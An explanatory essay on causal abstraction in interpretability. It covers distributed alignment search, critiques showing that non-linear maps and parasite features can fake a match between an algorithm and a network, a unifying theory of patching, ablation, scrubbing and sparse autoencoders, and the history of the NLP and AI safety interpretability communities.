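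The two sides agree on much of the practical advice. Wu and colleagues also found a representation of the name's position in the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70%, and almost no sign of one in the feed-forward layers. Geiger co-authored the published version of the critique (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Any network, any algorithm

DAS only rotates a vector before swapping some of its coordinates. Nothing in the theory requires this. A map between network and algorithm could also bend and fold the space of activations, as long as it can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with such maps the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, as far as swaps between real inputs can show, if five assumptions hold:

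- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, for every possible output, some state leads to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

These assumptions are mild. The set of possible sentences is countable, and the paper proves that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely gives every input its own state. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

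An absurd explanation shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a network labels sentence pairs as entailment (1) or neutral (0). Let V be 1 if the premise starts with a vowel and 0 otherwise. Let W be 1 if V's normal value differs from the correct label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm computes W directly from the sentences, so changing V doesn't change W. It outputs |V − W|, which is always the correct label when V has its normal value. If the base has V = 1 and W = 0, and the source has V = 0, then replacing the base's V with the source's should change the answer from entailment to neutral.

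To get the required answer from the network, we build a map that works like a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can assign each input its own coordinates, one for V and the rest for everything else about the sentences. After the swap, the coordinates describe the base sentences with the wrong value of V. No real input has these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state they translate back into. We choose one that the network labels "neutral", which the third assumption guarantees exists. Because the inputs are countable, there are always unused states left for the next combination. Once we have done this for every combination, the IIA is 100%, and the network only turns each chosen state into the chosen answer.

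Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. They therefore tried to learn one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network.

On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the hypothesis much better in early layers than in the last one, which seemed to show where the network combined its two intermediate results. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. IIA with this map exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

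The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences about two named people. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do it. The two smallest models never learn the task, even when fully trained. The largest starts to succeed after about 3,000 training steps. With the most complex map, its IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while with a rotation it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

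### Ways to limit the map

A map that has memorised its examples should fail on different ones. The non-linear map's IIA on the Pythia models was low when the training and test sentences used different names. The test sentences in the main experiment were also new, but they used the same names as the training sentences, and that was enough for a map to score 100% on a random model. A test on unseen inputs therefore needs inputs that differ in whatever the map could have memorised. The transfer tests for the price task in Alpaca did this well, and a model with random weights failed them completely.

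One can also prefer explanations that need simpler maps. Researchers had the same debate about powerful probes. They proposed control tasks and several ways of weighing accuracy against complexity but, as Sutter and colleagues note, never agreed on a principled answer.

The most common choice is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) do so in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* because a success is weaker evidence when non-linear maps are allowed. A linear swap also lets them compare the size of the change it makes with the size of the changes that ordinary inputs produce.

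This protects the test but does not show that networks store variables along straight directions. One reason to expect such storage is that later components read a vector mostly through weighted sums. In GPT-2, for instance, the heads that read the position of the name use a map that Makelov and colleagues describe as approximately linear. Such a head can read a variable stored along a direction in one step. But a network as a whole is non-linear, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored in ways no linear map can isolate. They also point out that it is circular to establish linear storage with a method that assumes it.

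They lean towards the linear view because rotations closely match the Pythia model's ability, but they say that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. In some cases a rotation's IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also connect things that a network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately silly hypothesis, that the gender of a subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. If this were true, "the man next to the counter" would take "is" and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are".

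Suppose that a language model represents a subject with two numbers. The first is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. The second controls the verb, which is plural if this number is positive and singular otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so the man is (−3, −1) and the woman is (3, −1). With the man as the base and the woman as the source, a swap along the diagonal between the two axes replaces the man's component in that direction with the woman's. The subjects differ by 6 in the first number, and the swap adds half of this to both of the man's numbers, so he becomes (0, 2) and the verb becomes "are". The reverse swap turns the woman into (0, −4), and the verb stays "is". Rotating the axes has made gender appear to control the verb, although the model never connects them.

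The paper calls this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. Unlike in the 2023 critique, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The model may well use gender elsewhere, to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the steering direction whenever a subject is plural. Wu and colleagues' defence, that real representations often overlap with directions the output ignores, therefore doesn't help here.

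With a weaker gender signal, from −1 to 1, the same swap would leave the man at (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. An invertible linear map can fix this because it can stretch as well as rotate. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and the inputs within each group are close enough together. For example, if the state must move by 4 to change the output and the groups are at least 2 apart, the map has to double every difference. Swapping two women who differ by 0.5 in the first direction then moves the state by 1, so every state must be more than 1 away from the point where the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations.

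The team found parasite features in real models by adding a small step to DAS. After the rotation, a linear map could stretch and shear just two of the dimensions. In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, this was enough for the gender of the subject to control the number of the verb. Pure rotations had a weaker effect.

Nobody would seriously propose that hypothesis, but the same method also found a carry in Llama's two-digit addition, where ordinary DAS had done poorly on the MIB benchmark. The researchers then moved the model's state within the two dimensions and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along a perpendicular direction added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10 from it. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the subject's number, the same direction both separated the inputs and steered the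 output.

Deleting the two dimensions for the carry lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't rely on those two dimensions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The researchers could also connect the carry signal to changes other than 10, which a real carry should not allow. Llama could still store a carry in a non-linear way, but a team could improve its score on this part of the benchmark without finding a carry.

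### Inputs that always agree

Even a fixed map can mislead if the inputs are too limited. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, considers a model with two inputs that are always equal. A simple version is:

- h = x₁
- output = h

The second input, x₂, has no effect. Suppose the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and consider the explanation that x₂ determines h, which determines the output. This explanation predicts the correct values on both inputs and the result of every intervention on h, so it passes as a causal abstraction even though it is wrong about the cause. On the excluded input (0, 1), it predicts 1, but the model returns 0.

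One commenter replied that any explanation depends on the range of inputs, because for any range one can invent a model that behaves as explained inside it and differently outside. The author agreed and said that researchers should think harder about which assumptions rule out such cases. Another commenter suggested attaching a condition to the explanation, here "x₁ = x₂". Many mechanisms in networks work only on typical inputs, and it would be unreasonable to reject every explanation that fails on some unusual input.

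The author accepts that the condition makes the predictions correct but denies that it makes the explanation good. The model uses x₁ even when the two inputs are equal, and someone who understood this could predict the answer for (0, 1) without having seen such an input. The objection matters most to people who want to use an explanation to predict how a system will behave in new circumstances. The condition seems sufficient for describing behaviour on a known set of inputs.

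### Random networks and margins of error

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. It runs a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and finds activations that correlate with whether a review is positive. A probe trained on the model's activations also predicts this better than chance.

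The paper distinguishes four problems that researchers often treat as one. An estimate can vary with the sample. Even the best explanation of the kind allowed may fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. And researchers may measure something other than what they claim to measure, as when they treat a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network uses a property.

The paper considers the third problem the deepest. In methods that intervene, the problem arises mainly from overdetermination, where a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The paper recommends testing the network further with more targeted interventions. For probes, where too many classifiers fit the same data, it recommends narrowing the class of explanations instead.

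It also recommends running every analysis on a comparison network that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as the same architecture with random weights, a network with one block reset, or a copy from early in training. This would have exposed the non-linear maps at once. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar, and a parasite feature might well pass it. A random network is unlikely to have a direction that neatly adds 10 to a sum, so the carry could look like something Llama had learned.

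Sampling error is the most tractable of the four problems. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, Asiaee treats IIA as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, which a researcher estimates from a sample. If all n swaps are independent draws from that population, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within ε of the true value when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

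For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of five percentage points then takes 738 swaps, and a margin of one point takes 18,445.

The formula applies when the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people stop when the results look good, which makes errors more likely. Asiaee therefore also provides intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them, including a version that needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in the paper's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they reweight the results to match the original population.

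The claim depends on the population of tests chosen, because an explanation may hold up when each test swaps about a tenth of its variables and do much worse when each test swaps half. The guarantee also covers only the score, not the interpretation, so a non-linear map on a random network could be correctly certified as having an IIA above 99%.

### Why the early experiments hid the problem

The first experiments on BERT matched a variable to the best of 36 whole vectors, with no learned parameters in the map. Picking the best vector can make a hypothesis look slightly more accurate than it is, but it cannot build a lookup table or combine gender with verb number. Swapping a whole vector also moves everything in it together, so signals that normally cancel still cancel. That is why swapping GPT-2's entire feed-forward layer changed no answers, while swapping one learned direction inside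 it changed some.

The drawback was that these experiments missed a great deal. Wu and colleagues note that the older swaps assume that each neuron has its own role, and would fail on variables that share neurons. The swaps therefore relied from the start on an assumption about how networks store information, which Sutter and colleagues identify in the Stanford paper of 2021. The assumption attracted little criticism, probably because it mainly made tests fail. Researchers worried about false successes only once they had a method that could reach 100%.

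Taking hypotheses from semantics also helped, because nobody had adjusted natural logic to raise a score, and it gives vowels no role in entailment.

But a well-established hypothesis can still be false of a particular network. Carrying the one is as well established in arithmetic as monotonicity is in semantics, yet looking for it in Llama led to a parasite feature. Semantics also doesn't help when a linguistic variable and an irrelevant property always occur together in the data, because even an experiment with whole vectors cannot show which of the two BERT is using.

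## One formal language for many interpretability methods

While critics argued over which maps to allow, the Stanford group was rewriting a long theoretical paper on interpretability methods. The paper treats patching, ablation, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS) as versions of the same comparison between a low-level and a high-level model.

### A paper with two titles

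Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, from linguistics, and Thomas Icard, from philosophy, posted the first version of the paper in January 2023 as *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. The Journal of Machine Learning Research published the final version in May 2025 as *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

| | January 2023 | May 2025 |
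|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3 | 11 |
| Offers a foundation for | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Interventions | Set variables to values | Also transform the variables' mechanisms |
| Methods | LIME, integrated gradients, effects of real-world concepts, mediation analysis, concept erasure, circuits | The same, plus path patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders, DAS and steering |
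| Probabilistic models | Closing section | Left out |

The subject changed less abruptly than the titles suggest. The first version already discussed the early work on circuits by Chris Olah and others, which came from the safety side, though it did not cite causal scrubbing, which Redwood had published only a month earlier. In the final version, Geiger and colleagues respond to Saphra and Wiegreffe's point that the term "mechanistic interpretability" often signals membership of a community. Geiger and colleagues prefer a narrower technical meaning, the causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms. By that definition, the 2020 studies of negation in BERT and gender bias in GPT-2 also belong to the field, regardless of who carried them out. The causality theorist Sander Beckers also contributed to the paper by reviewing it for the journal.

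The probabilistic section that was removed shows why networks are easier to study than patients. In a simple model, treatment and survival are two unrelated coin flips. In a more detailed model, half of all patients carry a gene. Patients without the gene survive only if doctors treat them, and patients with it survive only if doctors do not. Both models predict that half of all patients survive, with or without treatment, so their predictions match for each intervention on its own. But in the detailed model, each treated patient who survived would have died without the treatment, while in the simple model the treatment made no difference. Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed that an abstraction should also preserve what would happen to the same patient under several interventions. This requirement adds nothing for a network without randomness, because a researcher can run the same input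 again with a different intervention.

### From replacing mechanisms to transforming them

Suppose X is a digit, and Y is true if X is above 5. A hard intervention fixes Y at a value, such as true, whatever X is. A soft intervention gives Y a new rule, such as "true if X is 5 or less". The published theory adds a third kind, the interventional, which derives the new rule from the old one, for example by reversing whatever the old rule gives.

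Distributed features need this third kind. In the network that stores its two inputs rotated by 20°, each hidden unit carries part of both inputs, so fixing the units at constant values overwrites both. To set the stored first input to 1 without changing the second, we add (1 − x₁) times the first input's direction, (0.94, 0.34), to the values the units would otherwise have held, which no single pair of constants can do for every input.

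Interventionals are too general on their own, since any change to a model's mechanisms counts as one. Geiger and colleagues therefore pick out sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions in two ways: changing two different things gives the same result in either order, and changing the same thing twice leaves only the second change. They call such a set an intervention algebra.

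Their example is changing single digits of a number. Starting from 472, we can set the tens digit to 0 and the units digit to 9 in either order and get 409. Setting the tens digit to 0 and then to 5 gives 452, the same result as setting it directly to 5. The digits therefore behave like separate variables, although the model stores only one number. "Reverse Y's rule" fails the second requirement, because reversing twice restores the original rule.

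This gives exact meanings to some loose terms. A set of features is modular if a reversible change of coordinates turns them into variables that researchers can set separately in this way. A polysemantic neuron helps represent several concepts, as both hidden units do in the rotated network. In the simplest case, a rotation produces new coordinates that each represent only one concept. The linear representation hypothesis is then the claim that researchers need no changes of coordinates other than rotations.

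Geiger and colleagues chose not to build that hypothesis into the theory. They mention "onion" representations, which researchers found in simple recurrent networks and which are not linearly accessible. They want a framework "free of restrictive assumptions that may rule out meaningful structures". But without such assumptions, almost any algorithm can fit almost any network.

### From a network to an algorithm

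After choosing coordinates, a researcher still has to reduce many variables to a few. Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any variable alignment: ignoring some variables, merging others into clusters, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish. Philosophers also have reasons for merging values. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, "the crimson target made it peck" is misleading, because it suggests that a scarlet one would not have done so.

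The paper illustrates the three operations with a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its output is ½ (y₁ + y₂ + y₃), where y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₃ = x₁ + x₂. Geiger and colleagues ignore y₃, merge y₁ with y₂, and reduce the merged values to one bit, which is 1 if x₁ ≥ x₂. The resulting algorithm uses this bit to select which input to return.

That algorithm gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but it fails an interchange intervention. With base input (5, 3) and source input (3, 5), the swap changes y₁ and y₂ from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2. The bit changes to 0, so the algorithm returns the second input, 3, but the network still returns ½ (0 + 2 + 8) = 5. The network uses the size of the difference between the inputs but not which one is larger.

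Merging values by their sum instead, with D = y₁ + y₂, gives an algorithm that does pass:

- D = |x₁ − x₂|
- output = ½ (x₁ + x₂ + D)

The mistake does not affect the theorem, which is about variable alignments, not whether a given algorithm is correct. But even the test's developers can evidently be misled by a description that merely gives the right answers.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how a model really reaches its outputs. Geiger and colleagues turn this into a number by relaxing the commuting condition:

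faithfulness = S [ Sim( τ(M_L after I), M_H after ω(I) ) ], with I drawn from P.

As before, τ translates low-level states and ω translates interventions. The researcher chooses a similarity measure Sim, a distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that combines the results. For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, P is a distribution over interchange interventions, and S is the average. Beckers and colleagues' earlier measure of error uses a distance for Sim and the maximum for S. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just how often the network and the algorithm agree without intervention.

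Geiger and colleagues leave the choices open because researchers' needs differ. For safety reasons, someone might require a perfect explanation on certain inputs and accept a rough one on others. As a result, two studies can both report 90% faithfulness when they have measured quite different things, though the formula at least makes clear which choices researchers have to report.

### The high-level model behind each method

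LIME is a popular tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. The tree has internal steps, but LIME never compares them with anything inside the system, so in causal terms its high-level model has only two variables, with an arrow from the input to the output.

#### Activation patching

"Activation patching" can mean swapping in a state from another input, setting a state to zero, or changing it in some other way. Geiger and colleagues propose using the phrase for any intervention on hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" for the swap. If the researcher has a hypothesis about what the state encodes, that hypothesis is the high-level model.

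Path patching nests one interchange intervention inside another. To patch only the path through b in the tripling network (a = x, b = 2a, output = a + b), a researcher first runs the base input with a set to its value from the source run, and records b. The researcher then runs the base input again with b fixed at the recorded value.

#### Mediation analysis

Many patching experiments measure only how much a component affects the output. Mediation analysis describes these experiments with three variables: the input, the component and the output. In the tripling network, changing x from 1 to 5 raises the output from 3 to 15, a total effect of 12. Keeping x at 1 and setting a to 5 also raises the output by 12, so the whole effect passes through a. The implied high-level model is a chain from x to a to the output, with output = 3a.

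Setting b to 10 instead raises the output by only 8. The other 4 does not pass through b, so a model with b as its middle variable needs a second arrow directly from the input to the output. Under complete mediation, the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, and the model has no second arrow.

#### Ablation and concept erasure

When researchers delete information from a network, the implied high-level model has an input and a switch that both affect the output. The switch is off in normal use and on after the deletion. In the amnesic probing experiments, deleting part-of-speech information badly damaged BERT's predictions.

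The model has no variable whose values are "noun" and "verb". Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. In the 2023 version, they added that deleting directions found by linear probes may leave non-linear information behind and may remove other concepts that correlate with the target.

#### Causal scrubbing

Geiger and colleagues argue that the high-level model for causal scrubbing is another switch, not the explanation that Redwood's researchers want to test, because nobody intervenes on the explanation itself. The implied claim is only that the network behaves the same whether scrubbing is on or off.

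This is why causal scrubbing gave a perfect score to output = 5a − b, a false explanation of the tripling network. The subtraction has no counterpart in the model with the switch, so the experiment cannot test it.

The translation is not quite exact. It measures how often the scrubbed network gives the expected output, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel out, as they can in Redwood's averages.

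#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a vector into a much longer list of features, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features),

where a larger λ pushes more of the features to zero. This implies no high-level model at all. Geiger and colleagues treat it as a change of coordinates, which is exact if the decoder restores every vector perfectly. In practice it never does, so the translation is approximate. A second method then has to match features with high-level variables, for example by learning which features to swap so that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

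Perfect reconstruction would not be quite enough either. Consider an autoencoder that splits a number h into f₁ = max(0, h) and f₂ = max(0, −h), and restores it exactly as f₁ − f₂. If we set f₁ to 2 and f₂ to 3, the decoder returns −1, but encoding −1 gives f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1 instead of the values we set. The features are not separate variables in the sense the theory requires, because most combinations of their values never occur.

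#### Steering

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its output, for example by making the tone more cheerful. It can work even on parts of a network that carry no information. Makelov and colleagues describe a small network with a dormant unit whose value is always 0. Adding 2 to this unit raises the output by 4, but an interchange intervention on it has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0.

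Steering fits the theory if ω translates steering interventions instead of interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues warn that a steering analysis may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. But if an interchange analysis succeeds, the researcher can also control the network.

### How much of a foundation it is

Translating these methods into causal abstraction shows that ablation and causal scrubbing rest on nearly the same high-level model, although people use them to support very different claims. It also shows that a sparse autoencoder and DAS both change coordinates, but only DAS uses a hypothesis to choose the new ones. Readers can ask which variables an experiment's high-level model has, and so which claims its result could support.

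But some of the translations add little. A switch that turns on "whatever the network does after ablation" restates the result of the experiment in causal language. In the 2023 version, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that most popular methods need no more than three high-level variables. Fitting steering into the framework took only a different choice of ω. Because methods can fit the framework so easily, fitting it is not evidence that a method can be trusted. Integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of small changes to each neuron, is an exception. Geiger and colleagues said in 2023 that it is not a case of causal abstraction, though it can compute the result of an interchange intervention very inefficiently.

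The theory also leaves the researcher to decide which reversible maps to allow and where to get a high-level model. Under the theory, experiments can refute a claim that a set of features is useful, but only if something else restricts the maps. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest careful study of behaviour as one neglected source for the high-level model. Unexpected answers in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown can point to one algorithm over another before anyone examines the network's internals.

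"Foundation" is therefore a fair word for the definitions, but it is too strong if it means that researchers can use the theory alone to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

### Mediation as the organising idea

Mueller and colleagues also complain that interpretability lacks shared foundations, but they organise the field around mediation. Their basic question is which parts of a network to treat as mediators, the intermediate causes between input and output. They sort studies by the kind of mediator and how researchers search for it.

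Whole layers are few and easy to test, but each does many things at once. Single neurons are more precise, but they are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Groups of neurons are more expressive, but a BERT vector of 768 numbers has about 10²³¹ possible groups. There are infinitely many directions that cut across neurons, so researchers have to find them by training. Mueller and colleagues add that when a researcher disables one attention head, others sometimes compensate.

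Causal abstraction and mediation analysis can each be described in terms of the other. Geiger and colleagues treat mediation analysis as causal abstraction with a three-variable model. Mueller and colleagues describe DAS as a supervised search for one type of mediator, and a high-level causal graph as what researchers hope to build from the mediators they find. Both groups also think a sparse autoencoder needs a separate causal test, since its training only captures correlations.

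The practical difference is where an investigation starts. A researcher can measure the indirect effect of every neuron without any idea of the algorithm, which is an advantage for tasks that no theory covers. But when a model refuses a request, Mueller and colleagues ask whether it detected toxicity or merely reacted to the mention of a demographic group. A large indirect effect identifies a component that matters for the refusal. Deciding between the two explanations also requires a hypothesis about what the component encodes, and inputs for which the explanations predict different results. A researcher who tests such a hypothesis is doing causal abstraction, even if they don't use the term.

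The problem of unrestricted maps also applies to mediation. Mueller and colleagues recommend more work on non-linear mediators, but researchers can find a mediator for almost anything if they use a sufficiently flexible non-linear map.

### What it takes to carry out a computation

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock carries out every finite computation if we may pair its successive physical states with the computation's steps however we like. A common reply is that the pairing must also hold for inputs the program did not receive. If a different input would have changed the program's answer, the rock's states would have to differ in a matching way. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise by requiring the two models to agree under interventions as well as on what actually happens.

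In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as the basis for explaining a system by the computation it performs. They discuss both the philosophers' triviality arguments and the recent result about non-linear maps. Putnam's pairing is a lookup table for one history, and the non-linear map is a similar table that also covers the interventions, so requiring agreement under interventions rules out Putnam's pairing but not the non-linear map.

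Williams and colleagues instead draw on the philosophy of science to reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and they read causal abstraction as support for explanations at several levels. Geiger and colleagues' bubble sort example fits this view well. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly passing through it and swapping neighbours in the wrong order. Given 3, 2, 1, it produces 2, 1, 3 after the first pass and 1, 2, 3 after the second. One correct model includes every comparison, a coarser one includes only the list after each pass, and the coarsest includes only the sorted result.

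An algorithm can have correct descriptions at several levels, but some descriptions of it are still wrong. For example, selection sort gives the same final answer as bubble sort but doesn't correctly describe bubble sort's passes. Selection sort swaps the smallest remaining number into the next place, so its first pass turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, while bubble sort's first pass produces 2, 1, 3.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish two things that researchers call a "feature": the part of the network that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, and what it represents, such as positive sentiment. Interchange interventions test the causal role of the part that does the representing. Finding a location in BERT that behaves like the variable R supports the claim that changing that location changes the answer as changing R would. Whether the location represents the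 meanings of words, or some pattern in the text that always accompanies them, depends on what determines the content of a representation, which philosophers still dispute.

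## How the two research communities met

Researchers were already using the term "mechanistic interpretability" in at least four senses when Geiger and colleagues put it in the title of their framework paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe set out these senses in 2024. In the narrow technical sense, the term means explaining a network's behaviour through its internal causal mechanisms. In the broad technical sense, it means describing a network's internals by any method. The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the community that grew up around AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers all research on AI interpretability.

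Here is how the four senses would sort some kinds of work:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's interchange interventions on BERT, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP researcher's probe for tense | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Redwood's causal scrubbing, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A safety team's sparse autoencoder, with no interventions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

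Geiger's and Mueller's groups have argued for an even stricter standard, which requires a complete causal pathway from a model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work by AI safety researchers. The account of induction heads, for example, explains how a model continues a repeated passage but not how it recognises the repetition.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the NLP side and cite their own 2019 papers as part of that community's work. But they also discussed their history of the two communities with Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, two central figures on the AI safety side.

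### Separate beginnings

Interpretability researchers in NLP had their own meetings before anyone called the field "mechanistic interpretability". The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers about circuits in image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Saliency maps were then the main way to interpret image networks, but researchers increasingly doubted them.

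Studying internal mechanisms was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had been doing it for years. Machine learning researchers could easily have missed this, because many of them treated language as just an application. Saphra found that among papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

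Some of the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard these researchers' goals and methods from then on as a direct continuation of existing NLP research, but credit the newcomers with discoveries such as induction heads. Earlier work had described single attention heads, while the research on induction heads explained how two heads work together.

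The newcomers had different backgrounds and habits. Many joined from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Stefan Heimersheim, for example, earned a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge, worked at the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

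Until the middle of 2023, the safety community shared most of its results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some of its members opposed publishing because they feared that interpretability research would help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed, and safety researchers may have taken their silence on the forums as a lack of interest.

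On the safety side, Nanda had left Olah's team at Anthropic by 2022 and was working independently. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, he defined the field as the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks. He complained that its jargon was scattered across papers that weren't written as introductions, and he meant the glossary to fix this. Bereska and Gavves (2024) still found in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were blog posts and lists, several of them by Nanda.

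The field seemed very young to people who entered through these materials. The interviewer Robert Wiblin introduces Nanda as one of its founding figures and says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. This accurately describes the safety community, but far more than a handful of people were studying the internals of language models at BlackboxNLP before then.

### Complaints about rediscovery

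The safety community began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, and NLP researchers complained on social media that it did not know their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their internal representations, but objected that the paper ignored about five years of research on the subject. Jacob Andreas joked that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others wrote that particular results were not new.

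Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these posts to document a conflict, so the posts are good evidence that people were annoyed but not of how often rediscovery happened. Better evidence comes from popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability, which often began their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer could work through one and never come across amnesic probing or the experiments on negation in BERT.

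People could also enter the field quickly. Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has brought in many people from outside machine learning. Nanda later ran his own selection process. In the round that began in September 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours on a research problem. Around 32 went on to five weeks of paid exploration, and about eight of those would spend 12 weeks writing a paper under his supervision. This trains researchers efficiently, but it leaves them much less time to read older literature than a doctorate does.

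The clearest dispute over credit concerned activation patching. In his guide, Nanda attributed the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Belinkov, which located facts in GPT models and edited them. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had both used it on neural networks in 2020. They also note that Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded the 2022 paper. They take this as a sign that the field's boundary no longer followed any technical distinction.

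They are right about the dates, but the 2022 paper also came from academics, so the safety community was hardly claiming an academic invention for itself. Belinkov co-wrote both the 2020 study, with Vig, and the 2022 paper, which the guide credited. The different names probably added to the confusion. Vig's team used the term "causal mediation analysis", the Stanford team used "interchange interventions", and the 2022 paper used "causal tracing", so someone who searched for "activation patching" could have missed all three.

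Correct attribution mattered for more than credit, because a reader who traced the technique back only to 2022 would not have learned that the Stanford experiments had also used an algorithm to predict the result of each swap.

BlackboxNLP invited safety researchers to a panel on the subject in December 2023. Nanda, who took part, conceded that his community had begun to submit to general machine learning conferences but not to the specialised NLP venues that covered the same topics. The ACL's rules on preprints, which it has since relaxed, had been one deterrent.

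Saphra and Wiegreffe also observed that NLP researchers were adopting the newcomers' label, "mechanistic interpretability", partly to show that they were part of the conversation. By 2026 many safety researchers were using the label just as loosely. On their forums, "mech interp" now usually means any use of a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour, and the original project of reverse engineering a network is now called "ambitious mech interp". Some people find the broader usage perverse, since a probe need not reveal any mechanism.

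### Researchers who crossed over

Geiger came to AI safety through linguistics. As an undergraduate at Stanford in 2017, he worked with the linguist Lauri Karttunen on a dataset for natural language inference. His 2019 honours thesis asked whether neural networks could reason with natural logic. He began a doctorate in linguistics that September and finished it in December 2023, with Potts as his main adviser and Thomas Icard as co-chair of his committee. The talks listed in Geiger's CV show how his audience changed:

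| Date | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | A research group at the Allen Institute for AI | Modular representation in inference models |
| January 2022 | Psychologists at Stanford | Causal abstraction and computational explanation |
| April 2023 | A causal representation learning workshop in Tübingen | Distributed alignment search (DAS) |
| May 2023 | A conference on AI safety and mechanistic interpretability at MIT | Mechanistic interpretability via causal abstraction |
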